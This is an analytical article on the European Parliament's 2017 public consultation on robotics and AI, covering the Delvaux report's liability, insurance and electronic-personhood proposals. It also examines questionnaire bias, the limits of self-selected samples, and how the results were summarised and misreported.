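# The European Parliament's 2017 public consultation on robotics and artificial intelligence

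## The Delvaux report and the design of the consultation

The European Parliament's public consultation on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI) ran online from 7 February to 1 June 2017. Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs (JURI) requested it, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS), Parliament's in-house research department, wrote the questionnaires and analysed the answers. It received 298 complete responses, 259 from individuals and 39 from organisations. The questions grew out of a report by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg member of the Socialists and Democrats group, which JURI had adopted a few weeks before the consultation opened. The report concerned the civil law of robots: who should pay when a robot causes damage, whether the most advanced robots might one day have their own legal status, and whether the European Union needed a register of robots and an agency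 to oversee the field.

### A request for a law

JURI deals with civil and commercial law, company law, intellectual property and the ethical questions that new technologies raise. In January 2015 it set up a working group on robotics and AI, chaired by Delvaux, with members from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. The group's draft became the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), or the Delvaux report.

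Parliament could not turn that report into a bill. With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, as EIPA's *The EU agenda and the right of initiative* (2020) explains. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows Parliament, "acting by a majority of its component Members", to request a proposal from the Commission, which must tell Parliament why if it makes none (consolidated text, European Union, 2016). "Component Members" means everyone who holds a seat, present or absent, so a request needed 376 votes in favour in the 751-seat Parliament of 2017. In a later resolution, which the European Parliament's *Parliament's right of initiative* summarises, members complained that most requests adopted since 2011 had produced no result.

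Respondents were therefore commenting on ideas at least two steps away from becoming law. The Commission would first have to agree to draft legislation, and Parliament and the member states' governments would then have to pass it.

### What Delvaux proposed

Delvaux began with liability, where the report identified a gap. The Product Liability Directive of 1985 makes a producer pay for damage from a defective product even without proof of carelessness, but the victim must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A robot that keeps learning after its sale may do harm that nobody can trace to a defect or to a person who could have foreseen it. The Delvaux report set out two models for such cases and left the choice to an evaluation by the Commission. Under strict liability, as Delvaux defined it, the victim would not have to prove fault, only that damage occurred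 and that the robot's harmful functioning caused it. Under a "risk management" approach, the duty to pay would fall on whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, whether or not that person acted negligently.

Under either model someone must have the money to pay, so Delvaux proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Producers or owners of certain categories of robot would have to buy insurance, much as car owners do. But motor insurance covers the acts and failures of human drivers, and Delvaux wanted robot insurance to cover every party in the chain who might be responsible. The fund would pay where no insurance existed. Manufacturers, programmers, owners or users who contributed to it might also have their own liability capped in return. Delvaux was not consistent about how firm these proposals were. In the body of the report, insurance is "a possible solution"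 for the Commission to explore, while in the annex an obligatory scheme "should be established".

The most disputed idea is one item in a list of options for the Commission to consider. Under this option, at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could in the long run have the status of "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. An electronic person would be another kind of legal person, and a victim could claim against the robot itself. The item does not specify where the robot would get the money. Three paragraphs earlier, Delvaux had written that "at least at the present stage" responsibility must lie with a human.

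The remaining two proposals were administrative. An EU-wide register would list advanced robots "where relevant and necessary for specific categories". Anyone who dealt with a robot could use its registration number to look up the fund behind it and the limits of its liability. A European agency for robotics and AI would give technical, ethical and regulatory advice to public authorities and might run the register. Delvaux again asked the Commission only to "consider" such an agency.

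### The vote came before the answers

JURI adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. EPRS opened the consultation on 7 February. The full Parliament debated the report on 15 February and voted on it the next day.

Speakers in the debate agreed little on some of the points the public was then answering questions about. In the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok* (2017), the Hungarian edition of the verbatim record, Delvaux opened by insisting that robots are not human and that nobody means to treat them as such. Kaja Kallas, who spoke for the industry committee, objected to both strict liability and electronic personality because each would shift all the responsibility onto manufacturers or robots and leave users with none. Dita Charanzová, for the internal market committee, called electronic persons "pure science fiction"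 and also opposed a new agency. Carlos Moedas replied for the Commission that several EU laws already applied to robots, that the Commission was running its own consultation on liability for autonomous systems, and that Parliament's proposals would need "broader consultation" before anyone could draw conclusions about legislation.

Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017), which carries the text of the press release. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* matches the press release, but the summary in Parliament's procedure file, *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Both counts exceed the 376 votes that Article 225 required.

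Delvaux was unhappy with the result because of a dispute over jobs. Members deleted the suggestion of a general basic income and a recital (an introductory clause giving reasons for a resolution) on possibly taxing robots' work. They also deleted an item on collective claims by consumers. The passages on strict liability, insurance, the fund, the register, the agency and electronic persons reappear almost word for word in the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

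All this happened in the consultation's first nine days. CLEPA's *EP JURI* (2017), a March notice from the car-parts industry's association, gives 30 April as the deadline, but EPRS kept the questionnaires open until 1 June and presented preliminary results on 13 July. The answers could not have shaped the 2017 resolution, because JURI had settled its text before anyone responded and the plenary voted five months before EPRS presented any results.

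*Have your say on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence!* (Evas, 2017), the launch post by the EPRS analyst in charge, announced that Parliament would vote on the report that same month. The introduction to the long questionnaire asked for views on policy options in JURI's "draft report", but after the vote, for most of the consultation period, no such draft was pending. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of civil rights groups that replied on 24 April, cited the adopted resolution in its answers.

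### Who ran it, and what they asked

Parliament ran the consultation itself. Tatjana Evas's team, the European Added Value Unit of EPRS, carried it out at JURI's request and under its coordination, with help from Parliament's IT department. The committee therefore oversaw the questions about its own proposals.

At the launch, Evas said the consultation was meant to start a "broad based debate" on the Delvaux report and help assess whether further EU initiatives were feasible and what they should contain. It was also meant to supply material for a "cost of non-Europe" study, an EPRS estimate of what is lost when EU countries do not act jointly. Anyone could take part, in any of the EU's 24 official languages.

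There were two forms, both of which mixed tick-box and open questions. The general questionnaire, for the public, had 15 questions. The slides of Evas (2017), in *Public consultation on robotics and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the specialised questionnaire as 17 general questions plus 47 optional ones on particular policy fields. (The form's own introduction promised 15 in the first part, and EDRi's copy numbers them up to 16.) It was meant for companies, consumer organisations, academics, public authorities and others who dealt with robotics professionally. The optional questions fell under six themes:

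- ethics
- liability
- connectivity, intellectual property and the flow of data
- standardisation, safety and security
- education and employment
- institutional coordination and oversight

Respondents could choose among these themes. EDRi's *Response to the European Parliament's consultation on Civil Law Rules On Robotics* (2017), for instance, skips the second theme, and in several answers in the general part EDRi says only that the matter is outside its work. The total number of responses to the specialised questionnaire therefore does not show how many organisations answered any one question in it.

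### What respondents read first

Evas's launch post also carried a long background text that favoured EU-level action. It opened with the statement that robotics and AI raise issues that "require prompt intervention at EU level", and added a few lines later that JURI believed "the best legislative option is a European one". Both phrases come almost unchanged from the explanatory statement at the end of the Delvaux report, where Delvaux argued for adopting the report.

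On some points Evas's summary was more definite than the report. Delvaux had left open whether robots fitted existing legal categories or needed a new one, but the background text describes existing categories as "unfitted" to define what robots are. Delvaux had also acknowledged that current law covers harm traceable to a particular manufacturer, operator, owner or user, and that those parties could also be strictly liable. The background text's section on liability omits this and moves from the fact that robots cannot themselves be liable to the need for "a new, more up-to-date, legal framework". The text also presents as fact the premise for the proposed agency, that no central EU body existed and the lack of coordination was already hindering good responses. It does describe the economic promise of robotics at some length and calls for a "balanced regulatory approach". It contains no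 argument for leaving the law as it was or for waiting, although Moedas and several members of Parliament made such arguments in the chamber a week later.

It is hard to judge how much this mattered. The link to the questionnaire stood above the background text, so visitors could have skipped the text, and EPRS did not test a version with different wording for comparison. Still, some respondents objected to the questions themselves. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wrote in *Response to the European Parliament's Public Consultation on Civil Law Rules* that they "seem designed to elicit support" for a policy built on fear. EDRi, which wanted more regulation than New did, objected to two of the statements it was asked to support or oppose. It said that one was too broad to produce a meaningful answer and that the other endorsed a balanced approach, which is "hard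 to oppose" on any subject.

### An open consultation and a random sample

The consultation would not have been an opinion poll even if its questions had been perfectly worded. In a poll, researchers select people at random from a population, so they know each person's chance of selection and can calculate the likely error in the result. If 1,000 people selected this way all reply, and opinion in the population is evenly split, the result will be within about three percentage points of the true figure 19 times out of 20. EU Reporter cites the 2015 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey of the general population, which found that 72% of Europeans thought robots were good for society because they help people.

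Respondents to an open consultation select themselves. They have heard about the questionnaire, care enough to open it and have the time to finish it, and such people may well differ from the rest of the population on the very questions it asks. Suppose half of a population favours a rule and half opposes it, but supporters are three times as likely to respond. About three quarters of the responses will then favour the rule. More generally, if the true share in favour is *p*, and supporters are *k* times as likely to respond as opponents, the expected share in favour among the responses is *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). This share does not depend on the number of respondents, so ten thousand more responses at the same rates would not reduce the distortion. The value of *k* for the 2017 consultation is unknown, because nobody surveyed the people who did not respond.

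An open consultation can still bring in arguments, technical knowledge and objections that a random sample of the public would rarely supply, and the open questions in the specialised questionnaire gave organisations room to provide them. That was enough for the debate that Evas announced in February. By July the stated aim had changed slightly, from the "feasibility and content" of further EU initiatives in the launch post to "feasibility and support" in the slides that Evas presented. Measuring how much support a policy has among Europeans requires a random sample.

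## What individuals answered about robots, AI and regulation

Evas's July 2017 slides of preliminary results give the age, sex and education of the 259 individuals who answered. These respondents were far from representative of Europe's population on all three.

About 186 of the individuals who responded (72%) were men and 27% were women. The rest did not indicate their sex. Some 65% had a master's degree or higher, and 42% had studied or worked abroad. By age, 42% were 25 to 39, 36% were 40 to 54, and 9% were 15 to 24. Only 3% were over 65, although nearly one in five EU residents was 65 or older at the time.

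Replies came from 23 of the 28 countries then in the EU and from Norway, and 12 came from outside the EU. Germany, France and Spain supplied the most. Evas gave no totals by country, but 259 replies from some two dozen countries average about ten each, and most countries probably sent fewer because those three sent so many. That is too few to compare one country's opinion with another's. The slides give only the total for the 39 organisations.

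### Views of robots and of AI

The charts in the slides most likely show only individuals' answers, because every comment printed beside them is labelled with a nationality, a sex and an age range. The slides do not state whose answers each chart covers.

Respondents gave their general views of robots and of developments in AI separately, on a scale from strongly negative to very positive. Most were positive about both. Evas listed this as the first of three key findings. *Europeans Express Positive Views on AI and Robotics*, a summary of the results by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, attributes positive views to "the vast majority".

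Respondents then rated six statements about robots. Three were favourable: that robots are necessary for hard or dangerous jobs, that they are an efficient means of transport and delivery, and that they are good for society because they help people. Two were unfavourable, that robots steal people's jobs and that they create inequality. The sixth was that robots are a technology that requires careful management. Evas headed the results "generally positive attitude, yet need to carefully manage". Jobs and inequality do not appear in that heading, the key findings or the law firm's summary. Fear for jobs therefore probably did not stand out in the answers, even though Evas had opened the launch post by asking readers whether they worried about robots taking over their jobs.

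The slides report three negative statements about AI, that it is a threat to privacy, to humanity and to fundamental human rights. Respondents could express concern or a lack of it, but the chart had no statements about AI's benefits, as it did for robots. Privacy was the main worry, according to the slide's heading. McCarthy Tétrault reported that a majority was also concerned about a possible threat to humanity. That claim is doubtful, since the heading mentions only privacy and the key findings don't mention a threat to humanity.

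### What worried them, and where they wanted the EU to act

Respondents also said how concerned they were about each of six listed issues. The top four, in the law firm's order, were data protection, values and principles, liability rules, and EU competitiveness. Physical safety and intellectual property ranked lower. The Delvaux report had put liability first, but these respondents were more concerned about data protection, on which the EU had already adopted a general regulation in 2016.

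McCarthy Tétrault presented those four issues as the top reasons "in support of EU-wide regulation", but respondents had only stated how much each issue concerned them. Someone very concerned about EU competitiveness may conclude that the EU should not regulate robots, and some respondents who opposed regulation made that argument.

Respondents also rated five areas in a question about where EU regulatory action was "most urgent": autonomous vehicles, medical robots, care robots, drones, and the repair or enhancement of the human body. According to the law firm, opinion was almost equally divided among them. That result is hard to interpret because respondents rated each area on a scale from "not at all important" to "very important" and never had to choose one over another. People who mostly favoured regulation anyway would be expected to give similar scores across the list. The choice of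 areas also came largely from Parliament. Vehicles, elderly care, healthcare and drones were JURI's own priorities, and the launch post had named them as such.

### Nine in ten for regulation

The consultation's best-known result comes from a broad question about whether robotics and AI needed regulation at all. Of those who answered, 90% said yes, 6% said no and 4% chose "other". That is about 233, 16 and 10 people respectively if the base is the 259 individuals, and more if EPRS also counted the organisations.

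Respondents could answer yes to regulation whatever kind of rule they wanted. Someone who wanted a safety standard for drones would have given the same answer as someone who wanted a licence for every AI developer.

Supporters of regulation wanted to prevent abuse by industry and to protect consumers. They also mentioned ethics, human rights, data protection and privacy, and some argued that common standards would give companies certainty. The slides do not show how many people gave each reason. A Dutch woman wrote that central rules would prevent national laws from diverging in sensitive fields such as privacy and liability. A German woman thought that many existing rules and institutions would need to be extended or rethought from scratch.

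Those who answered "no" or "other" thought that it was too difficult or too early to regulate emerging technologies, or that rules would harm competitiveness and stifle innovation and creativity. Some distrusted regulation in general or wanted to limit it to broad principles. A Spanish man accepted it only as a last resort, for a market failure or a real danger. A German man expected every EU regulation to bring more bureaucracy and stagnation. Evas printed these two comments beside three from supporters of regulation. The answers themselves were split far less evenly, so the quotations show the range of views but not how common each was.

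### Who should regulate, and the 96% figure

The people who said yes then had a second choice. Regulation could be "left to Member State", or it could be "done jointly at EU-level or internationally". The second option took 96%. Evas labelled the chart "yes answers only", and the label changes what the figure means. Taking 96% of 233 gives about 224 people. As a share of all 259 individuals, that is 86%:

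0.90 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86

Of the other 35 or so, about 9 wanted regulation left to national governments, 16 wanted none and 10 answered "other".

McCarthy Tétrault reported instead that "96% of respondents" agreed that international regulation was desirable. The base is wrong because it includes people who had just said they did not want regulation. The firm also shortened "at EU-level or internationally" to "international". A respondent who wanted a worldwide treaty and thought the EU was the wrong body would have chosen the same option as one who wanted an EU directive and cared little about the rest of the world. The figure therefore shows that few supporters of regulation wanted to leave it to national governments, but not how many preferred the EU.

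The comments suggest that respondents saw a difference between EU and international rules. A Bulgarian man wanted both, with EU rules very soon, but expected international rules to take longer and have lower moral standards. A German woman preferred the EU because it can enforce its rules, and she thought getting every country to agree would take too long. A young French woman argued that AI has no residency or nationality, so neither national nor EU law alone could deal with it. Another French woman rejected central legislation altogether because she believed each people should decide for itself what is ethically good.

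Evas also listed respondents' arguments for acting at EU level, which included protecting European values, fair competition in the single market, better enforcement, greater speed, and the chance to set standards for the rest of the world. Among Portuguese and German respondents, one feared a race to the bottom between countries if the EU didn't act, and another thought that other regions would write the rules and press the EU to accept them. Competitiveness, which opponents had cited against regulation, appears here as a reason for it. The slides have no similar list for international or national rules.

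### The same statements in random-sample surveys

Four of the six statements about robots closely match statements that Eurobarometer had already put to random samples of Europeans. For Special Eurobarometer 427, interviewers questioned 27,801 people in all 28 member states in late 2014. According to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), 64% had a positive view of robots, down from 70% in 2012, and 85% agreed that robots were necessary for difficult or dangerous jobs. *Fresh Eurobarometer on Robotics*, a set of slides by the Commission official Juretzki, gives the same 85% and the results for the other three statements.

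Special Eurobarometer 460 is a closer comparison because its interviews took place in March 2017, while the consultation was open, so a change in public mood can hardly explain any difference between the two. Nearly 30,000 people took part face to face, and 68% thought robots and AI were good for society, as Innovators Magazine reported. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) repeated three of the survey's statements. The polling company Verian interviewed 26,415 people for it in 27 member states in April and May 2024. The report gives each result with its change since March 2017, so subtracting the change gives the 2017 figure.

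| Share who agreed | Late 2014 (robots) | March 2017 (robots and AI) | Spring 2024 (robots and AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They require careful management | 89% | 88% | 84% |
| They are good for society because they help people | 72% | 68% | 63% |
| They steal people's jobs | 70% | 72% | 66% |

In both the consultation and the surveys, most people thought well of these technologies and also wanted them kept under control. Privacy was a common worry in both. In 2014, for example, 66% of Europeans were concerned that civil drones threatened their privacy.

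The consultation's respondents may well differ from Europeans in general on jobs. About seven in ten Europeans told interviewers that robots steal jobs, in the same months in which the consultation was being answered. Evas did not mention jobs in the consultation's key findings, and probably would have if a similar share of respondents had agreed. Education may partly explain any difference. In 2024, 60% of people who had stayed in full-time education until at least the age of 20 agreed that robots steal jobs, compared with roughly 70% of those who had left earlier.

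The surveys cannot be used to check the two headline figures directly. The share of people who agreed that a technology needs careful management is close to the 90% who wanted regulation, but the companies that build robots or the hospitals that use them could provide that management. None of the three statements in the table is about legislation or the choice between national and EU rules.

The closest equivalent is a set of questions from spring 2024 about digital technologies at work. The European Commission found that, in a random sample of the public, 82% considered rules to protect workers' privacy important, 74% a ban on fully automated decisions, and 72% limits on the automated monitoring of employees. Again, the questions did not cover who should make these rules. The same survey found limits to the public's favourable opinion of robots, as only 48% wanted wider use of robots and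 AI outside the workplace and 43% did not. These answers predate the advances of the past two years.

### How far 259 volunteers can stand for the public

McCarthy Tétrault treated the consultation as a measure of "European public opinion" and found it much more positive than opinion in the United States, where the Pew Research Center had surveyed 4,135 adults in May 2017. However, the Europeans had chosen to fill in a form about robots, while Pew surveyed the American public. The gap may therefore reflect a difference between Europeans and Americans, or only a difference between enthusiasts and the general public. Eurobarometer 460, which conducted its interviews two months before Pew's, would have been a better comparison with Pew's survey.

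Part of the distortion can be roughly measured. In the 2024 survey, 66% of men and 60% of women thought robots and AI were good for society. Applying the consultation's ratio of men to women to those figures raises the overall result from 63% to about 64%, so the shortage of women alone would matter little. Education matters more, since agreement was 70% among people who had studied until 20 or later and 45% among those who had left school by 15. Age shifts the result in the same direction, with 75% agreement among people under 25 and 54% among those aged 55 and over.

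Pollsters often correct for such imbalances by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but with only 259 replies the result would be unreliable. The about eight respondents over 65 would have to represent nearly a fifth of the population, and each would shift the overall result by more than two percentage points. Weighting also would not fix the main problem, that these people were interested enough in robots to answer. Robohub reported that in 2014, 82% of Europeans who had used a robot had a positive view of robots, compared with 60% of those who had not. The respondent profile that Evas presented does not include experience with robots or occupation.

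The self-selection formula given earlier shows how much bias it would take to overturn the headline result. If people who favoured regulation were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, 90% among the responses would correspond to 75% in the population. They would have to be nine times as likely to respond for the true figure to fall to half. For the 86% who wanted regulation at EU or international level, a factor of just over six would reduce the true figure to half.

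Those are large majorities, and most Europeans may well have agreed that some regulation was necessary. But only about one EU resident in two million took part, so a link passed around a handful of interested groups could have produced majorities of that size. The 90% would have had a margin of error of about four points if the 259 had been a random sample, but they were not, so no margin can be calculated.

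*AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023) uses the Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, which received 1,216 contributions, to establish what companies, campaign groups and other non-state actors wanted from the coming law. It lists bias in who takes part as a possible concern. For public opinion, EPRS's opening analysis in the study by Martens and Garrez (2019), *Cost of non-Europe in robotics and artificial intelligence*, instead cites the 72% from Eurobarometer 427.

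## What the detailed questions found on liability, legal status and an EU agency

Most respondents wanted regulation. In the specialised questionnaire, under themes that respondents could skip, EPRS also asked who should pay when a robot injures someone and whether the victim should be able to sue the robot itself. Martens and Garrez report some of the answers in the 2019 cost of non-Europe study, citing the summary report that Parliament published on 8 December 2017. They give few figures and no reasons for the answers. The reasons have to be found in the submissions that organisations published themselves.

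### Liability, insurance and a compensation fund

On liability, respondents could answer that the current EU rules needed major modifications, some modifications or none. Other questions covered who should bear strict liability, and whether the EU should require insurance for robots and set up a fund for victims, as the Delvaux report had suggested. According to Martens and Garrez, opinion on the current rules was divided among the three answers, and "stakeholders" saw no need for either compulsory insurance or a fund. They give no percentages for these results and don't report the answers on who should bear strict liability. "Divided" could describe very different outcomes, but if the split was even, two thirds of those who answered wanted some change to the law.

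The Bar Council of England and Wales (2017), which represents over 15,000 barristers, "strongly" supported both compulsory insurance and a fund in its April submission, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. The submission drew on barristers' experience in fields such as aviation, insurance and road accidents, and borrowed most of its scheme from the rules for cars and aircraft. The scheme mainly aims to separate compensation from blame, so the victim claims from an insurer, which disputes liability with the other parties afterwards.

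Suppose a courier company's delivery robot hits a pedestrian, who breaks a wrist and loses €20,000 in wages and medical costs. Under the Product Liability Directive, the pedestrian would have to prove that the robot was defective, but the evidence would probably be in software and data that only the companies involved could see.

Under the Bar Council's scheme, the courier company must carry insurance, and a register links the robot's identification number to the insurer. The pedestrian claims directly against that insurer and needs to show only that there was an accident (an event that caused damage) and that the robot was involved. The insurer pays the €20,000 and can then try to recover it from whoever was at fault, such as a manufacturer whose software update made the robot worse at detecting people, or a repairer who fitted a sensor badly. The Bar Council saw no need to harmonise the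 rules for these recovery claims.

If the company had no insurance, or the robot drove off and nobody could identify it, a "Robot Insurers Fund" would pay instead. If a private person owned the robot, the insurance would come with it at the time of sale, last for the robot's lifetime and cover later owners.

The Bar Council wanted some cap on liability to avoid stifling the industry, which complicates the scheme for very large claims. If the cap were €1 million and a robot started a fire that did €3 million of damage, the victims would receive the first million whether or not anyone was at fault. Under the model the barristers took from aviation, the defendant would also owe the other €2 million unless it could prove it had not been negligent.

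The Bar Council's proposal goes further than Delvaux's version of strict liability, which still required proof of causation. The Bar Council deliberately avoided the word "caused" because proving causation could require an injured person to investigate the machine's design, maintenance and operation. But "involved" is a vaguer test. It is unclear, for example, whether a stationary robot is "involved" in an accident when a cyclist swerves around it and falls. The Bar Council itself raised a different problem. If a driverless car collides with an ordinary one and only the driverless car's insurer is strictly liable, that insurer will carry a disproportionate share of the cost. Its alternative was a single no-fault rule for all vehicles, as in France's *loi Badinter*.

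Insurers had already objected to compulsory cover on the day of Parliament's vote. EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017) includes a statement by Nicolas Jeanmart of the trade federation Insurance Europe, who criticised a "blanket" scheme for robot producers. He argued that compulsory insurance works only in specific cases and under certain market conditions. Jeanmart was responding to the resolution, not the questionnaire, but his objection concerns the same proposal. He and the Bar Council also disagree less than it appears, because the barristers wanted owners, operators or users to carry the insurance rather than producers, and they wanted the law to define carefully which robots needed it.

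EDRi skipped the liability theme but discussed liability under connectivity and intellectual property, so a tally of the liability theme alone would miss its views. It called the difficulty of identifying who is liable for harm to people an "even bigger problem" than breaches of privacy and security. It wanted clear product liability for companies that market robots without disclosing how their algorithms work or letting users audit them and fix security flaws. Owners of intellectual property are often unwilling to share source code and design details, and EDRi welcomed Parliament's proposal to open these up for accident investigations. In the delivery robot case, such access would help the insurer find out who was at fault.

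### Who the 60% were

The questionnaire also asked whether robots should have a specific legal status and, if so, what type. Martens and Garrez report that around 60% of "the respondents" were against it, the only figure they give for a contested proposal. They do not specify which respondents, and they switch from "respondents" to "stakeholders" in the same sentence when they discuss insurance.

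In the same passage, Martens and Garrez report that 21% thought a better regulatory framework would help if the EU wanted to encourage innovation and competitiveness. They also report that respondents valued EU action because it avoids divergent national standards (17%), strengthens fundamental rights and ethical rules (14%) and makes cross-border business easier (11%). EDRi's completed copy of the specialised questionnaire has questions on both points, numbered 3 and 7, and the answers EDRi ticked include "better regulatory framework".

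The liability figures also changed between Evas's July slides and the 2019 study. In the slides, 35% of respondents were strongly concerned and 39% concerned, and liability ranked third. In the study, those figures were 51% and 30%, and liability was "by far the most urgent concern". A different group of respondents would explain the change.

The 60% therefore most likely refers to people and organisations that filled in the specialised questionnaire and chose to answer this question. Nobody has published how many did. The figure would represent about 23 opponents if all 39 organisations and nobody else answered, or six if only ten respondents did. Nothing in the study supports applying it to all 298 responses, which would give about 179 opponents. The remaining 40% were not necessarily in favour, since some may have had no opinion.

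The low percentages in the same passage need some care too. It would be odd if only 21% of respondents wanted a better regulatory framework when 90% had said yes to regulation in the broad question. But respondents could tick several answers to question 3, and EDRi ticked three. If the percentages are shares of all the ticks, then

share of respondents = share of ticks × average number of ticks per respondent

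If each respondent ticked three boxes, 21% of the ticks would come from 63% of the respondents. Martens and Garrez write "21 % of the respondents", so reading the figure as a share of ticks is a guess, but it would remove the apparent contradiction.

### The case against electronic persons

The Bar Council also opposed giving robots legal status, at least for the 10 to 15 years that the proposed legislation was meant to cover. Its first argument was that legal status rarely settles who is liable. When an agent causes a loss while acting for somebody else, the law needs detailed rules to decide whether the principal is liable, whether the two are humans or companies. Parliament would therefore still have to write all the liability rules if it made robots legal persons.

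The barristers also asked what counts as one robot. They borrowed an example from the legal scholar Burkhard Schafer, in which a company owns a hundred cars that run identical software and communicate constantly with each other and with a central server. The fleet could be one robot, a hundred robots, or even several hundred, since each car's components also communicate with each other. If robots were electronic persons, a victim would need to know whether the money available for compensation was one car's or the whole fleet's.

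The Bar Council also argued that because AI in 2017 could do only particular tasks, nothing in the nature of the machines justified calling them persons. Duties and rights written for a particular kind of machine could serve any useful function of personhood. The premise that AI can do only particular tasks is now out of date, because today's leading models work across a great many fields, but the first two arguments don't rely on it. The submission left the question of personhood open for when general AI arrives. Lawmakers would then face strange problems, such as whether a human's right to employment prevails over an electronic person's.

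The Bar Council wanted rules for each sector instead of a general legal status. Drones would fall under aircraft liability. Industrial robots already came under EU machinery law, and implanted medical robots might need a special definition of damage, because a device that fails without hurting the patient can still make another operation necessary. Robot makers also saw no need for electronic persons. In an industry statement in The Robot Report, again a response to the resolution, they said that such a status was unnecessary and that technical autonomy should not be confused with consciousness. They also rejected compulsory insurance, a fund and registration as costly bureaucracy for small and medium-sized companies.

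### Support for EU rules and support for an agency

Under the questionnaire's theme of institutional coordination, respondents could choose a new EU agency, an existing one or neither as the source of expertise on robotics. Evas's July slides and Martens and Garrez's account of the consultation give no figures for the answers.

McCarthy Tétrault nevertheless listed "strong support for a central EU regulatory body" among the key findings, though its own list of results includes nothing about a body of any kind. The firm probably based this finding on a result it did list, that 96% preferred joint regulation to national regulation.

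Someone can easily want EU rules without an EU agency. The Product Liability Directive has applied across Europe since the 1980s, and national courts decide the cases. National authorities enforce most of the EU's data protection law. Someone could also want an agency without new rules, because the agency in the Delvaux report would mainly have advised public authorities, which needed no new legislation on robots. The term "regulatory body" suggests more power than that. EDRi called harmonised legal action at EU level "essential", but its published response contains no answers on institutional coordination.

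Some of Parliament's summaries overstated the call for an agency. A European Parliament research post of 9 February 2017 by Rafal Manko described the Delvaux report as calling for legislation "setting up an EU Agency for Robotics", although Delvaux had asked the Commission only to consider creating one.

The Bar Council mentioned the agency once, while discussing ethics. It thought that different industries needed their own ethical guidelines, and that a European agency would be better placed than Parliament or the Commission to write them and monitor compliance. The form offered a choice between a new agency and an existing one, but the Bar Council did not compare the two.

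### Privacy, and copyright for works made by robots

EDRi spent most of its response on personal data. Asked to choose up to three main risks of autonomous robots and AI, it chose privacy, security and personal data protection. It argued that a care robot collects health data, and that a household robot that obeys spoken commands needs a microphone, which has to listen all the time unless the user turns it on with a button. The robot then sends data to other machines over a network, EDRi wrote, where the owner can no longer control the data and the law is harder to enforce.

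EDRi also did not trust manufacturers to solve this individually, because one badly secured product can endanger a network even if every other company has done its work properly. It therefore wanted a legal minimum standard of security. On the flow of personal data, however, it thought that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already covered the issues and that "a new legislative proposal is not needed".

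EDRi gave its firmest answer on copyright. The questionnaire asked whether the EU should draw up criteria for deciding when a work produced by a computer or robot is an "own intellectual creation", the standard a work must meet for copyright in the EU. EDRi strongly opposed such criteria. It quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. EDRi added that creativity is defined in terms of human consciousness. It also cited a warning from Parliament's industry committee that new intellectual property rights in robotics could hamper innovation.

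EDRi's appeal to Lovelace is hard to reconcile with its warning, a few answers later, against treating field tests as conclusive, because a robot's AI can change constantly and develop its own behaviour as it learns. If so, the robot does things that nobody knew how to order it to do. This objection does not affect the argument from consciousness or the industry committee's point about innovation.

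### The wording of the questions

The Bar Council complained that it was unclear what it was supposed to define, because the questionnaire referred variously to "smart", "autonomous" and "advanced" robots, and sometimes just to robots. In the copy that EDRi completed, the first question in the ethics theme is about the risks of autonomous robots, and the second is about a common definition of a smart robot. The third is about which characteristics of a smart robot the definition of an autonomous robot should reflect, and the fourth proposes a register for advanced robots. Because the terms vary, people who supported the register may have had quite different machines in mind. EDRi also asked for clarification, and was neutral on the definition and undecided about the register.

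The Bar Council also objected to what the suggested definition would exclude. One criterion required a robot to have a "physical support", which seemed intended to exclude pure software. The barristers thought it would be anachronistic to regulate machines with bodies but not machine learning, which American courts were already using to help decide on bail. Another criterion, that a robot is not alive in the biological sense, would exclude robots that researchers had built from biological components.

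EDRi's objection that nobody could oppose a "balanced approach" is fair, but it applies to only one statement in a list. EDRi opposed another statement in that list, on copyright criteria. Easy agreement was more of a problem in the ethics theme, where respondents rated the importance of various measures without having to rank them. EDRi marked all four proposed measures "very important". The next two questions begin "You have indicated", followed by the view that the EU should adopt an ethical framework or a code of conduct. They therefore seem to have been addressed only to supporters, and high scores for the details of a code would tell us little about opinion among all respondents.

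New made the broadest complaint, that the questions invited respondents to support rules based on fear instead of rules that support innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2017), the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation, published the same statement on 2 May.

The first part of the specialised questionnaire does not fit that description well. Its questions cover what holds back market development and how the EU could encourage innovation, create growth and jobs, and raise productivity. Only two or three concern risks or harmful effects. New's criticism fits the general questionnaire better, if the slides show all of its statements about AI, because the ones shown are all negative.

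The specialised form leans towards EU action. Respondents had to say what action the EU "should" take and where its intervention was "most urgent". One question asked whether a lack of EU law, or outdated EU law, had brought innovation to a standstill, but not whether too much law had. Opponents could still choose "no EU action" or "no intervention", and under the liability theme they could answer that the rules needed no modification. Those options make the questionnaire less one-sided than New suggested, though respondents who wanted less EU law than already existed had to explain that in the open fields.

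## How Parliament presented and used the results

Parliament released the results in stages between July and December 2017. It published the answers about the Delvaux report's most disputed proposals last, almost ten months after the full Parliament voted on those proposals.

### July, October and December 2017

Evas presented the first results on 13 July, six weeks after the questionnaires closed, and summarised them in three key findings: most respondents had positive attitudes towards robotics and AI, a large majority wanted public regulation, and this regulation should happen at EU level, international level or both. The third finding rightly leaves open whether respondents preferred the EU or a wider agreement, but it omits the label "yes answers only", which Evas had put on the chart behind it. The key findings also omit the objections to regulation and the worry about privacy, both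 of which appear on earlier slides.

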